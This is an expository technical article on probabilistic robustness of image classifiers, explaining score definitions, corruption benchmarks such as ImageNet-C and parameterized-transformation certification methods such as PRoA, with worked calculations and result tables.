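# Probabilistic robustness measured over natural transformations and generative-model neighborhoods

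## What a probabilistic robustness score measures

An image classifier assigns each image one label from a fixed list, such as "car" or "cat". Probabilistic robustness is the probability that the classifier still gives the right label after a random change to the image. A score of 0.98 for one photograph means the classifier correctly labels 98% of the randomly changed versions of that photograph.

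Most research on neural network robustness studies a stricter property, that no small change can make the classifier fail. It grew out of the discovery of adversarial examples, images that the network misclassifies after changes a person hardly notices. The probabilistic version is newer. In *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trace the first formal definition of probabilistic robustness to a 2019 paper by Stefan Webb and colleagues, and *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) still builds on the same framework.

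### The formula and its three ingredients

Write h for the classifier, x for an image and y for its true label. A neighborhood of x is the set of changed versions of x on which the classifier should keep its answer. Building one takes a map T, which turns the image and a parameter t into a changed image T(x, t), and a set A of allowed parameters. A probability distribution μ over A then settles how often each change occurs. The probabilistic robustness score of x is

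S(x) = P[ h(T(x, t)) = y ], with t drawn from μ.

This is also an expectation, the average over μ of a value that is 1 if the classifier labels the changed image correctly and 0 if it doesn't. When t is drawn from μ, the distribution of the images T(x, t) is known as the perturbation distribution.

The most common change is noise added to the pixels, so T(x, t) = x + t, where t holds one number for every number in the image. The set A is then a norm ball, which contains every t whose size is at most some radius. Size can be measured by the L2 norm (Euclidean length) or the L-infinity norm (the largest change to any single number). *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025), a guide to the field, gives the definition in this form, with a perturbation distribution confined to a ball around x.

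The formula does not require noise, though. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car that should still be classified as a car under any rotation of up to 5 degrees. Here t is a single number, the angle. Suppose a classifier recognizes the car up to 4 degrees either way and fails beyond that. If all angles between −5 and 5 degrees are equally likely, the score is 0.80. If the probability instead peaks at 0 degrees and falls linearly to zero at ±5 degrees, the same classifier scores 0.96 on the same photograph. If all angles between −10 and 10 degrees are equally likely, it scores 0.40, assuming it keeps failing past 5 degrees. The map matters too, because rotation leaves empty corners, and filling them with black produces a different image from filling them by mirroring. Readers therefore learn rather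 little about the classifier from a score reported without its T, A and μ.

The distribution may also depend on the image. Wang, Zhang and colleagues point out that camera noise can increase in darker regions of an image and that motion blur depends on the object's speed, whereas constant background vibration affects every image alike.

Nobody can try every t, so evaluators usually draw a sample of parameters from μ, run the classifier on each changed image and report the fraction of correct answers. With N independent draws, the standard error is the square root of S(1 − S)/N. Relatively few draws are enough when the score is around 0.9. Many more are needed when failures are very rare, because a failure that happens once in a million draws will probably not turn up in ten thousand. Webb and colleagues addressed this with multilevel splitting, which breaks the estimate of a rare event's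 probability into a chain of estimates for less rare events.

### Which label counts as correct

The formula compares the classifier's answer with y, the true label of the unchanged image. Zhao's definition instead compares it with h(x), the classifier's own answer on the unchanged image. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, object that comparing with h(x) lets a useless network score perfectly by giving the same wrong answer everywhere, so they use the true label when judging a whole network.

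They also describe a third option, which is to compare the answer with the true label of the changed image. This is the right comparison in principle, but usually nobody has labeled the changed image, so the score uses y instead. That is sound only if the change preserves the label, meaning that the changed input still belongs to its original class. Faint pixel noise rarely threatens this requirement, but larger changes can. A handwritten 6 turned upside down becomes a 9, and a classifier that correctly answers "9" is marked wrong. Every neighborhood in the later sections has to meet this requirement, whether by limiting the size of the change, by checking the images, or by assumption.

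### The worst case, and why random pixel noise is mild

Worst-case robustness, also called adversarial robustness, uses the same T and A but drops μ. An input gets a 1 if the classifier is correct for every t in A, and a 0 otherwise. The worst-case value can never exceed the probabilistic score, because a value of 1 means the classifier is correct on every draw, and the score cannot be lower than 0. Wang, Zhang and colleagues prove the same ordering for averages over a dataset. They also place a third measure between the two, which is the minimum probabilistic score over a set of possible distributions.

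The two quantities suit different threats. An attacker searches for a t that makes the model fail, so a model that scores 0.999 is still vulnerable if such a t is easy to find. The changes caused by a dirty lens or a noisy sensor aren't chosen to make the model fail. Zhao connects worst-case robustness with security and the probabilistic score with reliability, where keeping the risk of failure below an acceptable level is enough.

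Mu and Lim (2025) note in *Get Global Guarantees* that even a small grayscale image of a digit can have more than 10^200 neighbors, too many to check. An attack algorithm that finds no failure proves nothing about the neighbors it did not check, but a random sample gives an estimate of the score with a known margin of error.

The gap between the two can be very large in a norm ball, and a short calculation shows why. A color image in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small photographs, has 32 by 32 pixels with three color values each, so it consists of d = 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. With an L-infinity radius of ε = 8/255, each number may move by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. Uniform noise on this range has variance ε²/3 per number, so its typical L2 length is ε√(d/3) = (8/255) × 32, or about 1.0. A perturbation that moves every number by the full ε has length ε√d, or about 1.7, which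 is only √3 times as long.

A linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and chooses between two labels by the sign of the total. If all weights have the same size a, some positive and some negative, the worst perturbation moves every number in the harmful direction and shifts the total by aεd. Under random noise, most of the contributions cancel, and the standard deviation of the shift is only aε√(d/3). The worst-case shift is √(3d) = √9,216 = 96 times this standard deviation.

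Suppose an image's total differs from zero by 5% of the worst possible shift. An attacker can flip its label by changing each number by 0.4/255, less than half a brightness step. Random noise at the full radius of 8/255 flips the label only if it shifts the total at least 4.8 standard deviations in the wrong direction, which happens less than once in a million draws. So the image's worst-case value is 0, while its probabilistic score is above 0.999999.

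The calculation is a special case of older theory. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved that linear classifiers tolerate random noise better than adversarial perturbations by a factor of order √d. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, extended the result to other norms and showed how the factor depends on the weights. For L-infinity noise, it is of order √d when the weights have equal size, and about 80% of that when the weight vector points in a random direction. If only one weight is nonzero, there is no such gap, because only one coordinate's noise affects the output and no other noise can cancel it.

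Franceschi and colleagues argue that the decision boundaries of deep networks are nearly flat close to typical images, even though the networks are not linear. They tested this on VGG-19, a large image classifier of the time, by measuring how much uniform noise it took to change the label in 1.5% of draws on 200 ImageNet photographs. Their formula gave close estimates for every norm they tried. Most images kept their label even after compression to 3 bits, which visibly degrades them.

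The noise is harmless because it is random in all directions at once, and giving an attacker a small amount of control over the direction removes much of that protection. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, considered an attacker who can choose any perturbation within a randomly selected subspace with 1% of the dimensions. Against a linear classifier, this attacker needs a perturbation only about ten times as long as an unrestricted attacker would need, and it may still be too small to see.

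Trained networks show the same gap. In 2019 Wang, Webb and Rainforth reported that a network with ordinary training correctly labeled 89.4% of CIFAR-10 test images under uniform noise with a radius of roughly 8/255, but 0.0% under an adversarial attack with the same radius. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 229 trained models, reports a similar result for a standard ResNet-18 network, which scored 97.64% under uniform noise of radius 0.03 but had 0% accuracy under AutoAttack, a strong suite of attacks. The noise score depends on the radius, and fell to 47.07% at radius 0.12.

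### From one image to a dataset, and tolerance

S(x) describes a single image. To score a whole classifier, evaluators usually average S(x) over a test set, which estimates the chance of a correct answer when both the image and the change are random. The result depends on which images are included. Zhang and colleagues include only images that the classifier gets right before any change, so their score of 97.64% covers only the 94.85% of test images in that group. Multiplying the two gives about 92.6% over all test images, ignoring the occasional wrong answer that noise corrects.

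Another way to summarize the scores is to set a tolerance, the largest failure probability at which an input still counts as robust. With a tolerance of 5%, an image passes if S(x) is at least 0.95, and the classifier's grade is the share of images that pass. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar proposal, to require robustness to most perturbations instead of all of them. For the ResNet-18 above, 95.04% of the correctly classified images pass at a tolerance of 10%, 93.48% at 5% and 89.82% at 1%.

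The average score and the share of images that pass at a given tolerance can differ widely. If every image has a score of 0.94, the average is 94%, but no image passes at 5% tolerance. If the classifier never fails on 94% of the images and always fails on the rest, both figures are 94%. Which classifier is preferable depends on whether occasional errors on every image are worse than constant errors on a few.

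Wang, Webb and Rainforth give a related medical example. Training for worst-case robustness might produce a network that no perturbation can fool on 80% of scans but that random noise often fools on the other 20%. They would prefer a network that withstands 95% of random perturbations overall, even if far fewer scans are safe from every perturbation.

Mu and Lim object to using a tolerance because it adds a parameter that must be justified and makes the result hard to interpret. The score becomes the probability that a probability stays below a threshold. Sampling can only estimate the inner probability, so the evaluator also needs a confidence level. The required number of samples is easy to calculate. If none fail, 59 samples are enough to claim a failure probability below 5% with 95% confidence, while a tolerance of 0.1% requires about 3,000.

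The complaint that the 5% threshold lacks justification seems fair, since 5% is little more than a round number. If each frame of a video were a new random draw, an image that only just passes would be misclassified about once a second at 20 frames per second. Zhao would derive the acceptable risk from the system around the classifier, for instance from how often a safety function may fail when called upon, but he describes a rigorous method for this as an open problem.

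### Why move beyond pixel noise

Zhao's guide lists 15 papers on evaluating probabilistic robustness. Twelve perturb images with noise in a norm ball, two use what he calls semantic perturbations, such as rotation and translation, and one alters characters in an image generator's text prompts. Wang, Zhang and colleagues add that the usual uniform and Gaussian distributions were meant only as illustrations. They say the assessor should choose a distribution that fits the application and support it with evidence, though they consider this often infeasible.

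Few of the changes that a camera or scene produces resemble independent per-pixel noise, though sensor noise comes fairly close. When a camera tilts, fog drifts in, or the sun goes behind a cloud, neighboring pixels change together, and the cancellation that made independent noise harmless may not occur.

The linear classifier shows how much this can matter. Instead of independent noise, a crude change of brightness adds the same random number, between −8/255 and 8/255, to every value in the image. No value moves further than before, but if all the weights are positive, the standard deviation of the total is √d, or about 55, times as large, and the brightest and darkest settings reach the full worst-case shift. The effect is smaller when the weights have mixed signs, and it can vanish. A high score under pixel noise therefore doesn't guarantee a high score under a change of lighting, which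 has to be measured with its own neighborhood.

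## Image corruptions as a neighborhood

ImageNet-C has long been the standard set of corrupted images for testing classifiers. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made it by applying fifteen simulated defects, such as a change of brightness, to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. A set of such defects, each at several strengths, is called a corruption family, and the strength setting is called the severity.

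### How ImageNet-C works

Three of the fifteen types are noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse noise) and four are blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom). Four imitate weather or daylight (snow, frost, fog and brightness). The last four, which the benchmark calls digital, are contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression. Each type has five severities, so every photograph has 75 corrupted versions.

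To make foggy images, a program generates a new random cloud pattern for each clean photograph and draws it over the scene, using the fog settings for the chosen severity. Some corruptions, such as JPEG compression at a fixed quality, have no random part. The program saves every corrupted image as a lightly compressed JPEG, so a photograph with Gaussian noise also has slight compression damage. Each corrupted image keeps the original's label, which assumes that the label still fits. This assumption is fairly strong at the top severities, because Hendrycks and Dietterich describe the range as running from negligible to "pulverizing".

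The official metric is mean corruption error, or mCE. For each corruption type c, the evaluator adds up the classifier's error rates at the five severities and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012:

CE(c) = [E(c,1) + … + E(c,5)] / [E_AlexNet(c,1) + … + E_AlexNet(c,5)].

The mCE is the average of the fifteen values, written as a percentage. Each error rate is divided by AlexNet's because some corruption types are harder than others. AlexNet gets 92.3% of images wrong under impulse noise but 56.5% under changed brightness. In 2019 ResNet-50, then a standard network, had an mCE of 76.7%, so its error rates were on average about three quarters of AlexNet's.

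Much of that improvement came from ResNet-50's higher accuracy on clean images, where its error rate was 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also computed a relative mCE, which subtracts each network's clean error from its error on corrupted images. ResNet-50 scored 105.0 on this measure, so corruption reduced its accuracy slightly more than AlexNet's.

### The distribution behind the average

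Without the division by AlexNet's error, the calculation is a probabilistic robustness score. The parameter t consists of a corruption type, a severity and any random numbers the program needs. The distribution μ gives each type probability 1/15 and each severity probability 1/5. The average accuracy over all 75 combinations estimates the mean of S(x) over the test set. For the ResNet-50 of 2019, the published figures imply an average error of about 61%, or a score of about 0.39.

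Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as an average over corruptions, weighted by the approximate frequency of each in the real world. Their benchmark weights corruptions equally, which is a very rough approximation of those frequencies. Under equal weights, frosted-glass blur is as likely as JPEG compression, the heaviest snow is as likely as the lightest, and undamaged photographs have probability zero.

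Dividing by AlexNet's errors changes the weights again. A corruption type on which AlexNet does well has a small denominator, so each additional error there raises the mCE more. Apart from a constant factor, the mCE is a weighted average of the error rates, with weights of 9.1% for brightness, 8.5% for JPEG compression and 5.6% for impulse noise, compared with 6.7% each under equal weighting. These weights result from the errors of a 2012 network and were not chosen as estimates of how often each corruption occurs.

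An invented example shows how much the weights can matter. Two classifiers face two types of corruption at two severities.

| | Error of classifier A | Error of classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Mild noise | 20% | 25% |
| Severe noise | 40% | 75% |
| Mild fog | 25% | 10% |
| Severe fog | 55% | 40% |
| **Average, all four equally likely** | **35.0%** | **37.5%** |
| **Average, fog 80% and noise 20%** | **38.0%** | **30.0%** |
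| **Average, mild 80% and severe 20%** | **27.5%** | **25.5%** |

A is better when the four conditions have equal weight. B is better when fog makes up more than 57% of cases, or when mild corruption makes up more than two thirds. The choice of reference network can also reverse the order. If the reference network has a 90% error rate under noise and 50% under fog, A's mCE is 56.7 and B's is 52.8, even though all four conditions count equally before the division. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that any baseline can be used, which is true for putting the corruption types on a similar scale but not for ranking classifiers.

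Such reversals occur with trained networks too. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021) splits ImageNet-C's fifteen corruption types into two groups. Two of the training methods it compares are ANT, which adds adversarially learned noise to training images, and AugMix, which trains on blends of ordinary image edits. On the eight types of noise, blur and pixelation, ANT had a mean corruption error of 60 and AugMix 66. On the other seven types, ANT had 68 and AugMix 65. ANT has the lower error averaged over all fifteen types, but AugMix would have the lower error if the second group had more than two thirds of the weight.

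Severity can also change which model does better. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) lists failure figures for a range of image models at each ImageNet-C severity. A medium-sized vision transformer fails slightly less than a larger one at severity 1 (7.1 against 7.7) but much more at severity 5 (50.1 against 41.3).

### Types that measure the same thing

Laugros and colleagues split the list this way because some corruption types overlap, meaning that a network robust to one is usually robust to the other. To measure the overlap between two types, they trained one network on images with the first corruption, another on images with the second, and a third on clean images. For each type, they then divided the gain from training on the other type by the gain from training on that type directly. The overlap score is the average of the two fractions, with negative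 results set to 0. It is 1 for identical types and 0 if training on neither type helps with the other.

The three kinds of noise overlapped strongly, and noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression, which all damage texture, overlapped significantly. The pattern was very similar for two network architectures. An improvement in resistance to damaged texture therefore counts many times in the average. Two further corruptions, one that paints over the border of the image and one that covers a random square, had no overlap with anything in ImageNet-C. ANT, which had greatly improved the ImageNet-C results, raised the corruption error from 53 to 58 for the border and from 63 to 71 for the square.

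Laugros and colleagues call ImageNet-C unbalanced and recommend adding only corruptions that don't overlap with those already on the list. That is sensible for a general test of robustness, but it doesn't give a probability of failure in use. If a night camera produces noise in half of its images, noise should have half the total weight, regardless of how many types of noise the benchmark includes.

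### Corruptions unlike the training images

Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the fifteen test corruptions, but they allow other kinds of augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of images. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) showed in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that augmentations permitted by this rule can still resemble the test corruptions. They trained networks on small images with geometric edits, such as shifts, but no blur, and the networks became better at recognizing images with motion blur. The training procedure sometimes overlaid several shifted copies of an image, which looks much like motion blur.

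A network can learn to handle a corruption from a few similar training examples. When Mintun and colleagues trained a network on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, its error on impulse noise stayed low until the share of noisy images was almost zero. They also used a trained network's features to measure the distance from each test corruption to the nearest of 100,000 sampled augmentations. For 12 of 15 corruptions, this distance had a rank correlation above 0.6 with the error.

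Mintun and colleagues then built ImageNet-C-bar to be as different from ImageNet-C as possible. They wrote 30 new corruptions from common image filters and noise patterns and kept the ten farthest from the old ones in the feature space, including checkerboards, concentric sine waves, sparkles and underwater light ripples. They chose five severities per type so that a ResNet-50 with ordinary training would make about as many errors on the new set as on the old. If another training method shows a larger difference, the cause is then probably the method rather than a harder test.

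| Training method (ResNet-50, 2021) | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AutoAugment (learned editing policies) | 55.0% | 55.7% |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% |

Patch Gaussian's advantage over ordinary training fell from 8.8 points on the old corruptions to 1.1 points on the new ones, which put it behind AutoAugment. AugMix kept more than half of its gain, perhaps because it uses a wider range of edits. Five other models, whose robustness did not come mainly from augmentation, showed no consistent decline.

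The new average also depends on which corruptions it includes. Without the checkerboard and one type of noise, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian have errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, almost the same as the 57.4% for ordinary training. The set is useful for testing how far robustness gains carry over to unfamiliar corruptions, but its average is a poor guide to failure rates in use because cameras seldom produce checkerboards.

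### Adding the depth of the scene

Another criticism of ImageNet-C is that it treats a photograph as a flat surface. Its motion blur smears near and far objects equally, whereas a moving camera blurs near objects more. *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (Kar, Yeo and colleagues, 2022) introduced 20 corruptions, most of which use the distance from the camera to each point in the scene. These corruptions improve the map T in the score's notation.

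Their fog obscures distant objects more than near ones. Each pixel becomes a mixture of its original color, with weight w = exp(−βd), and the color of the haze, with weight 1 − w. Here d is the distance from the camera and β sets the thickness of the fog. With β at 0.03 per meter, an object 10 meters away keeps 74% of its own color and an object 50 meters away keeps 22%. For motion blur, the program turns the photograph into a cloud of points in space, moves a virtual camera through it and combines the views.

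Where a corruption type has a counterpart in ImageNet-C, Kar and colleagues set the severities so that both versions differ from the clean image by the same average amount on a standard similarity measure. Their main tests used indoor scenes and networks that estimate the orientation of surfaces, so the results are error sizes rather than rates of wrong labels. Training on flat corruptions reduced the error by 10% on flat corruptions but by 3% on 3D ones. Adding 3D corruptions to training raised the reductions to 17% on flat corruptions and 12% on 3D ones.

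They also made a version for ImageNet, whose photographs come without depth measurements, using a network to estimate the depth. The estimates seem good enough for this purpose, since on scenes with known depth, errors under corruptions made from estimated and true depth had a correlation of 0.79. ANT had a better mCE than AugMix on the flat corruptions, but the two performed similarly on the 3D ones.

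There is less evidence that the 3D corruptions are more realistic. Kar and colleagues compared 200 images with simulated focus blur against versions made in Adobe After Effects, a professional editing program, and found a correlation of 0.80 between the errors. Flat defocus blur matched the After Effects versions less well. But the comparison covers only focus, and the After Effects images are simulations too. A later section covers whether scores on simulated corruptions predict accuracy on real photographs.

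### Models that have already seen the corruptions

The concern about training data has grown since 2021 because many image models now learn from huge collections of web images, which include many blurred, noisy and compressed photographs. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, easily found images resembling ImageNet-C's corruptions in LAION, one such collection. By a standard measure of distance between image sets, LAION was about 40 from ImageNet-C and about 70 from their new test set.

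That set applies six deliberately artificial distortions, among them photo mosaics, stickers and shapes that cover the object. Li and colleagues tested 58 models on 16 broad classes. Scores on a matching version of ImageNet-C had leveled off, while scores on the new distortions varied widely. The best models matched or outperformed the best of 19 people tested in a laboratory.

However, exposure to corrupted images does not guarantee a low failure score. In the 2025 comparison by severity, a CLIP model trained to match 400 million LAION images with their captions averaged 38.4 on the failure scale, hardly better than ResNet-50 at 39.3. SigLIP, a larger model of a similar kind, averaged 23.8, and the best vision transformer, trained on labeled ImageNet photographs, averaged 21.3.

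Li and colleagues want to know how models handle the unexpected, so corruptions that a model has already seen in training make their test less informative. Familiar corruptions are not in themselves a problem for a probabilistic robustness score, because a classifier that has learned to cope with blur from many blurred images does fail less often when the camera is out of focus. This doesn't mean it copes equally well with a defect that is missing from both its training data and the test.

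### How current models score

*DINOv3* (2025), which introduces an image model trained without labels, reports that its model has the best corruption robustness on ImageNet-C among the leading image models compared. Much of the newer testing concerns vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. The score can be applied to these models by replacing the class label with the correct answer.

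*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) is the broadest of these tests. It applies 49 types of change to images, most at three severities, for a total of 133 settings. Its main comparison covers nine open-weight models from the Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma families. With clean images, the models correctly answered between 85.3% and 90.7% of 869 multiple-choice questions from MMBench, a test of visual understanding. The published figures imply that each model's accuracy fell by only 1.7 to 3.5 percentage points when averaged over all settings. If every setting is equally likely, the probabilistic robustness scores are therefore between about 0.82 and 0.89. The largest of these models has 30 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the biggest commercial systems.

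The worst setting for each model lowered its score by far more, between 26 and 34 points. A loss of 34 points in one of 133 settings lowers the average by only a quarter of a point. But if that setting is a resizing step applied to every image before it reaches the model, the score in use would be near 0.55 instead of 0.85. Enlarging the image (upsampling) and elastic stretching were among the most harmful changes.

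The implied weights also differ from those of ImageNet-C. Noise has 9% of the total weight, compared with 20% in ImageNet-C, and the ten types that alter color or tone have 23%. A model's average on one benchmark is therefore not comparable to its average on the other.

Some of the changes may not preserve the correct answer. Inverting the colors lowered the models' scores on MMBench by 10.1 points, and turning the image upside down reduced performance more than 39 of the 42 corruptions did at high severity. But a red car turns cyan when its colors are inverted, and an object at the top of a picture is at the bottom after a flip. If a question asks about color or position, a model that describes the changed image correctly gets marked wrong.

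Blur remains difficult in other tests. *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) gives results for a version of LLaVA, an open vision-language model, at severity 3. Of the four ImageNet-C corruption categories, blur gave the lowest score on all six question sets.

### Fixed severities and single draws

Severity levels are not comparable across corruption types. Saxena and colleagues found that low-severity frosted-glass blur lowered MMBench scores by an average of 8.1 points, while a high-severity reduction in brightness lowered them by 1.6. Within each type, the designers picked a handful of settings. ImageNet-C, for example, tests five fog densities and none in between, and nothing suggests that those five are equally common outdoors.

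ImageNet-C contains one random draw for each photograph, corruption type and severity. That is too few for some uses but plenty for a dataset average because, as Wang, Webb and Rainforth point out, the errors in the estimates for individual images largely cancel. With 50,000 photographs, the standard error of the average for one corruption type at one severity is at most 0.22 percentage points.

A single photograph has only 75 versions, so its score changes in steps of 1.3 percentage points. At a tolerance of 1%, one failure is enough to reject the photograph, and at 5%, up to three failures are allowed. Whether it passes can depend on the random placement of snowflakes. An evaluator can rerun the snow program with new random numbers, but rerunning JPEG compression, or any other corruption without a random part, produces the same image at a given strength. For those corruptions, more draws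 help only if the strength can vary continuously.

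## Rotations, color shifts and other parameterized transformations

A rotation can have any angle, so an evaluator can make as many rotated versions of a photograph as computing resources allow. Rotation is a parameterized transformation, a change specified by one or more numbers. These numbers are the t in the formula for the score, and their permitted ranges define the set A.

### From a few numbers to a changed image

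Rotating an image by an angle θ about its center and then shifting it by (δu, δv) moves the pixel at position (u, v), measured from the center, to

u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu
v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv.

For example, rotating an image by 30 degrees and then shifting it by (3, 0) moves the pixel at (10, 0) to about (11.7, 5). Multiplying the sines and cosines by a factor s also enlarges or shrinks the image. Programs store the six coefficients in a 2×3 affine matrix. Moved pixels rarely land on the pixel grid, so the program computes each new pixel as a weighted average of the nearest old ones.

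The program also has to fill the corners that rotation leaves empty. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) trained networks with black corners and tested them with mirrored ones, and vice versa. Accuracy dropped significantly in both cases.

*PRoA* (Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend, 2022) shifts hue by adding an angle to each pixel's position on the color wheel, and changes saturation by multiplying it by 1 + θ_s. It adjusts contrast and brightness by replacing each pixel value x with (1 + θ_c)x + θ_b, cut off at 0 and 255. Both θ_c and θ_b range from −30% to 30%. If 30% brightness means 30% of the full scale, setting both to 30% turns every value above 137 into 255, so the brighter parts of the picture lose all detail.

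Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and the pixels around it. A pixel at distance k gets a weight proportional to exp(−k²/2θ_g), where θ_g ranges from 0 to 9. At θ_g = 9, the original pixel contributes less than 2% of its new value. Zhang and colleagues assume that people would still see the original class throughout these ranges, which is doubtful for the strongest blur on a CIFAR-10 photograph 32 pixels wide.

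### Random draws and the worst case

These transformations have so few parameters that an evaluator can approximate the worst case by trying a grid of settings. Engstrom and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about 10% of the image size. Their grid combined 31 angles with five horizontal and five vertical shifts, giving 775 versions of each image. The same approach is infeasible in a norm ball, which contains far too many images to check.

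They compared accuracy on random draws with accuracy on the grid, where an image counts as correct only if the network gets every version right.

| Dataset and training (2017) | Unchanged images | Random draws | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training on pixel changes | 80.2% | 58.3% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10, random rotations and shifts | 90.0% | 90.9% | 58.9% |
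| CIFAR-10, worst of 10 random changes | 91.3% | 92.4% | 69.2% |
| ImageNet, standard | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |
| ImageNet, worst of 10 random changes | 76.1% | 73.2% | 52.8% |

Randomly drawn rotations and shifts alone lower the standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by 32 percentage points. Random pixel noise at the usual radius does far less damage, so the cancellation that protects a classifier from noise offers little protection here. Adversarial training on pixel changes did not help. Training on random rotations and shifts nearly eliminated the drop from random draws on CIFAR-10, but the grid result was still about 30 points lower.

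Scores also vary widely between images, which the averages don't show. If every CIFAR-10 image had the same score of 0.609, the standard network would classify all ten random versions correctly for only 0.7% of images. The measured figure was 20.1%, so the failures must be concentrated in some of the images. The same calculation for ImageNet gives 1.0%, compared with a measured 47.8%.

Grid search works better than gradient-based attacks for rotations and shifts. When attacks change pixel values, they follow the gradient, the direction in which the network's error grows fastest, and reliably find near-worst cases in a norm ball. But when Engstrom and colleagues followed the gradient of the angle and shift for 200 steps, the standard CIFAR-10 network still had 62.7% accuracy, slightly more than under a single random draw. The error has many small peaks as the angle changes, and gradient-based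 attacks get stuck on them. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) confirmed that grid search finds the most failures.

The grid result is only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, because the network may fail at settings between the grid points. The angles are 2 degrees apart, and on ImageNet the shifts are 12 pixels apart. The angles at which a network misclassifies an image often form several separate intervals, which makes the grid more likely to miss some of them.

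A grid can also estimate the probabilistic robustness score if the transformation has one uniformly distributed parameter, such as a rotation angle. The evaluator divides the range into m equal intervals and tests the midpoint of each. If the classifier switches between right and wrong at B angles, the estimate is off by at most B/(2m). With four switches and 100 test angles, the error is at most 2 percentage points, whereas the standard error of 100 random draws can be as large as 5 points. However, the evaluator doesn't know B in advance and so can't state the grid's error with confidence. Random draws avoid this problem and also work better with many parameters.

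In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared equally spaced and random sampling by measuring how far a version of CLIP's internal representation of an image spreads out under JPEG compression. Five equally spaced compression settings gave a stable value, while random sampling needed about 20. However, the spread depends mainly on the extremes, and equal spacing always includes the ends of the range. Estimating how often a classifier fails usually takes many more samples.

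### How PRoA decides whether an image passes

PRoA tests whether one image's failure probability is below a tolerance τ, which Zhang and colleagues set at 5%. It needs only the classifier's output probabilities.

1. Run the classifier on the unchanged image and take half the gap between its two highest output probabilities: d = (p₁ − p₂)/2.
2. Draw a batch of random parameters, transform the image with each and run the classifier again.
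3. Count a draw as stable if no class probability has moved by d or more.
4. Compute the stable share of all draws so far, together with a margin of error ε.
5. Certify the image if the stable share minus ε is at least 95%. Reject it if the stable share plus ε is below 95%. Otherwise draw another batch, until the draws reach a preset limit.

Stable draws always keep their label. Another class can overtake the top class only by closing a gap of at least 2d, which requires at least one of the two probabilities to change by d or more. But an unstable draw can also keep its label. Suppose the classifier gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three classes, so d is 0.15. If a rotation raises the first to 0.9, the label stays the same and the classifier is more confident, but the draw counts as unstable because a probability has changed by 0.3. PRoA therefore tends to underestimate how often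 the label stays the same, and it can reject images whose label changes in fewer than 5% of draws.

The margin of error has to allow for repeated checking. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, assumes that the evaluator fixes the number of draws in advance. An evaluator who checks after every batch and stops at a convenient moment has more chances to be misled by luck. PRoA uses an adaptive version that holds at whatever point the sampling stops. After n draws, with a permitted error probability δ, the margin is

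ε = √[ (0.6 ln(log₁.₁ n + 1) + ln(24/δ)/1.8) / n ].

At 99.99% confidence (δ = 10⁻⁴), the adaptive bound needs about 3,830 draws to pass an image that never fails, while the ordinary Hoeffding bound needs about 1,980. If the evaluator instead fixes the number of draws and requires zero failures, 180 are enough, because an exact calculation accounts for the low variance of near-certain outcomes. However, this test would reject an image with a true failure rate of 1% about five times out of six, while PRoA would eventually certify such an image if all its other draws were stable.

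PRoA can leave images close to the threshold undecided. In a test of 500 CIFAR-10 images under brightness and contrast changes, with a limit of 10,000 draws and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, it certified 434, rejected 52 and left 14 undecided.

The paper does not specify the distribution over which these probabilities are computed. Its definition refers only to a probability measure on the transformed images, its appendix lists parameter ranges, and its algorithm applies a "random transformation". Uniform sampling is a natural guess, but the omission matters because a certificate holds only for the distribution used to compute it. The paper's confidence levels, as high as 1 − 10⁻³⁰, account only for sampling error, not for a poor choice of distribution.

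### Random, grid and certified accuracy compared

Zhang and colleagues tested two ResNet18 networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, one trained normally and the other trained adversarially against pixel changes of limited L2 size. The certified column gives the share of images that passed at 99.99% confidence.

| Transformation | Training | Grid | Random | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, up to 35 degrees | ordinary | 26.9% | 76.8% | 32.0% |
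| | adversarial | 16.5% | 74.5% | 15.4% |
| Translation, up to 30% of width | ordinary | 62.8% | 89.6% | 79.4% |
| | adversarial | 56.5% | 79.3% | 61.7% |
| Brightness and contrast, up to 30% | ordinary | 72.6% | 92.7% | 84.1% |
| | adversarial | 31.5% | 73.9% | 35.7% |
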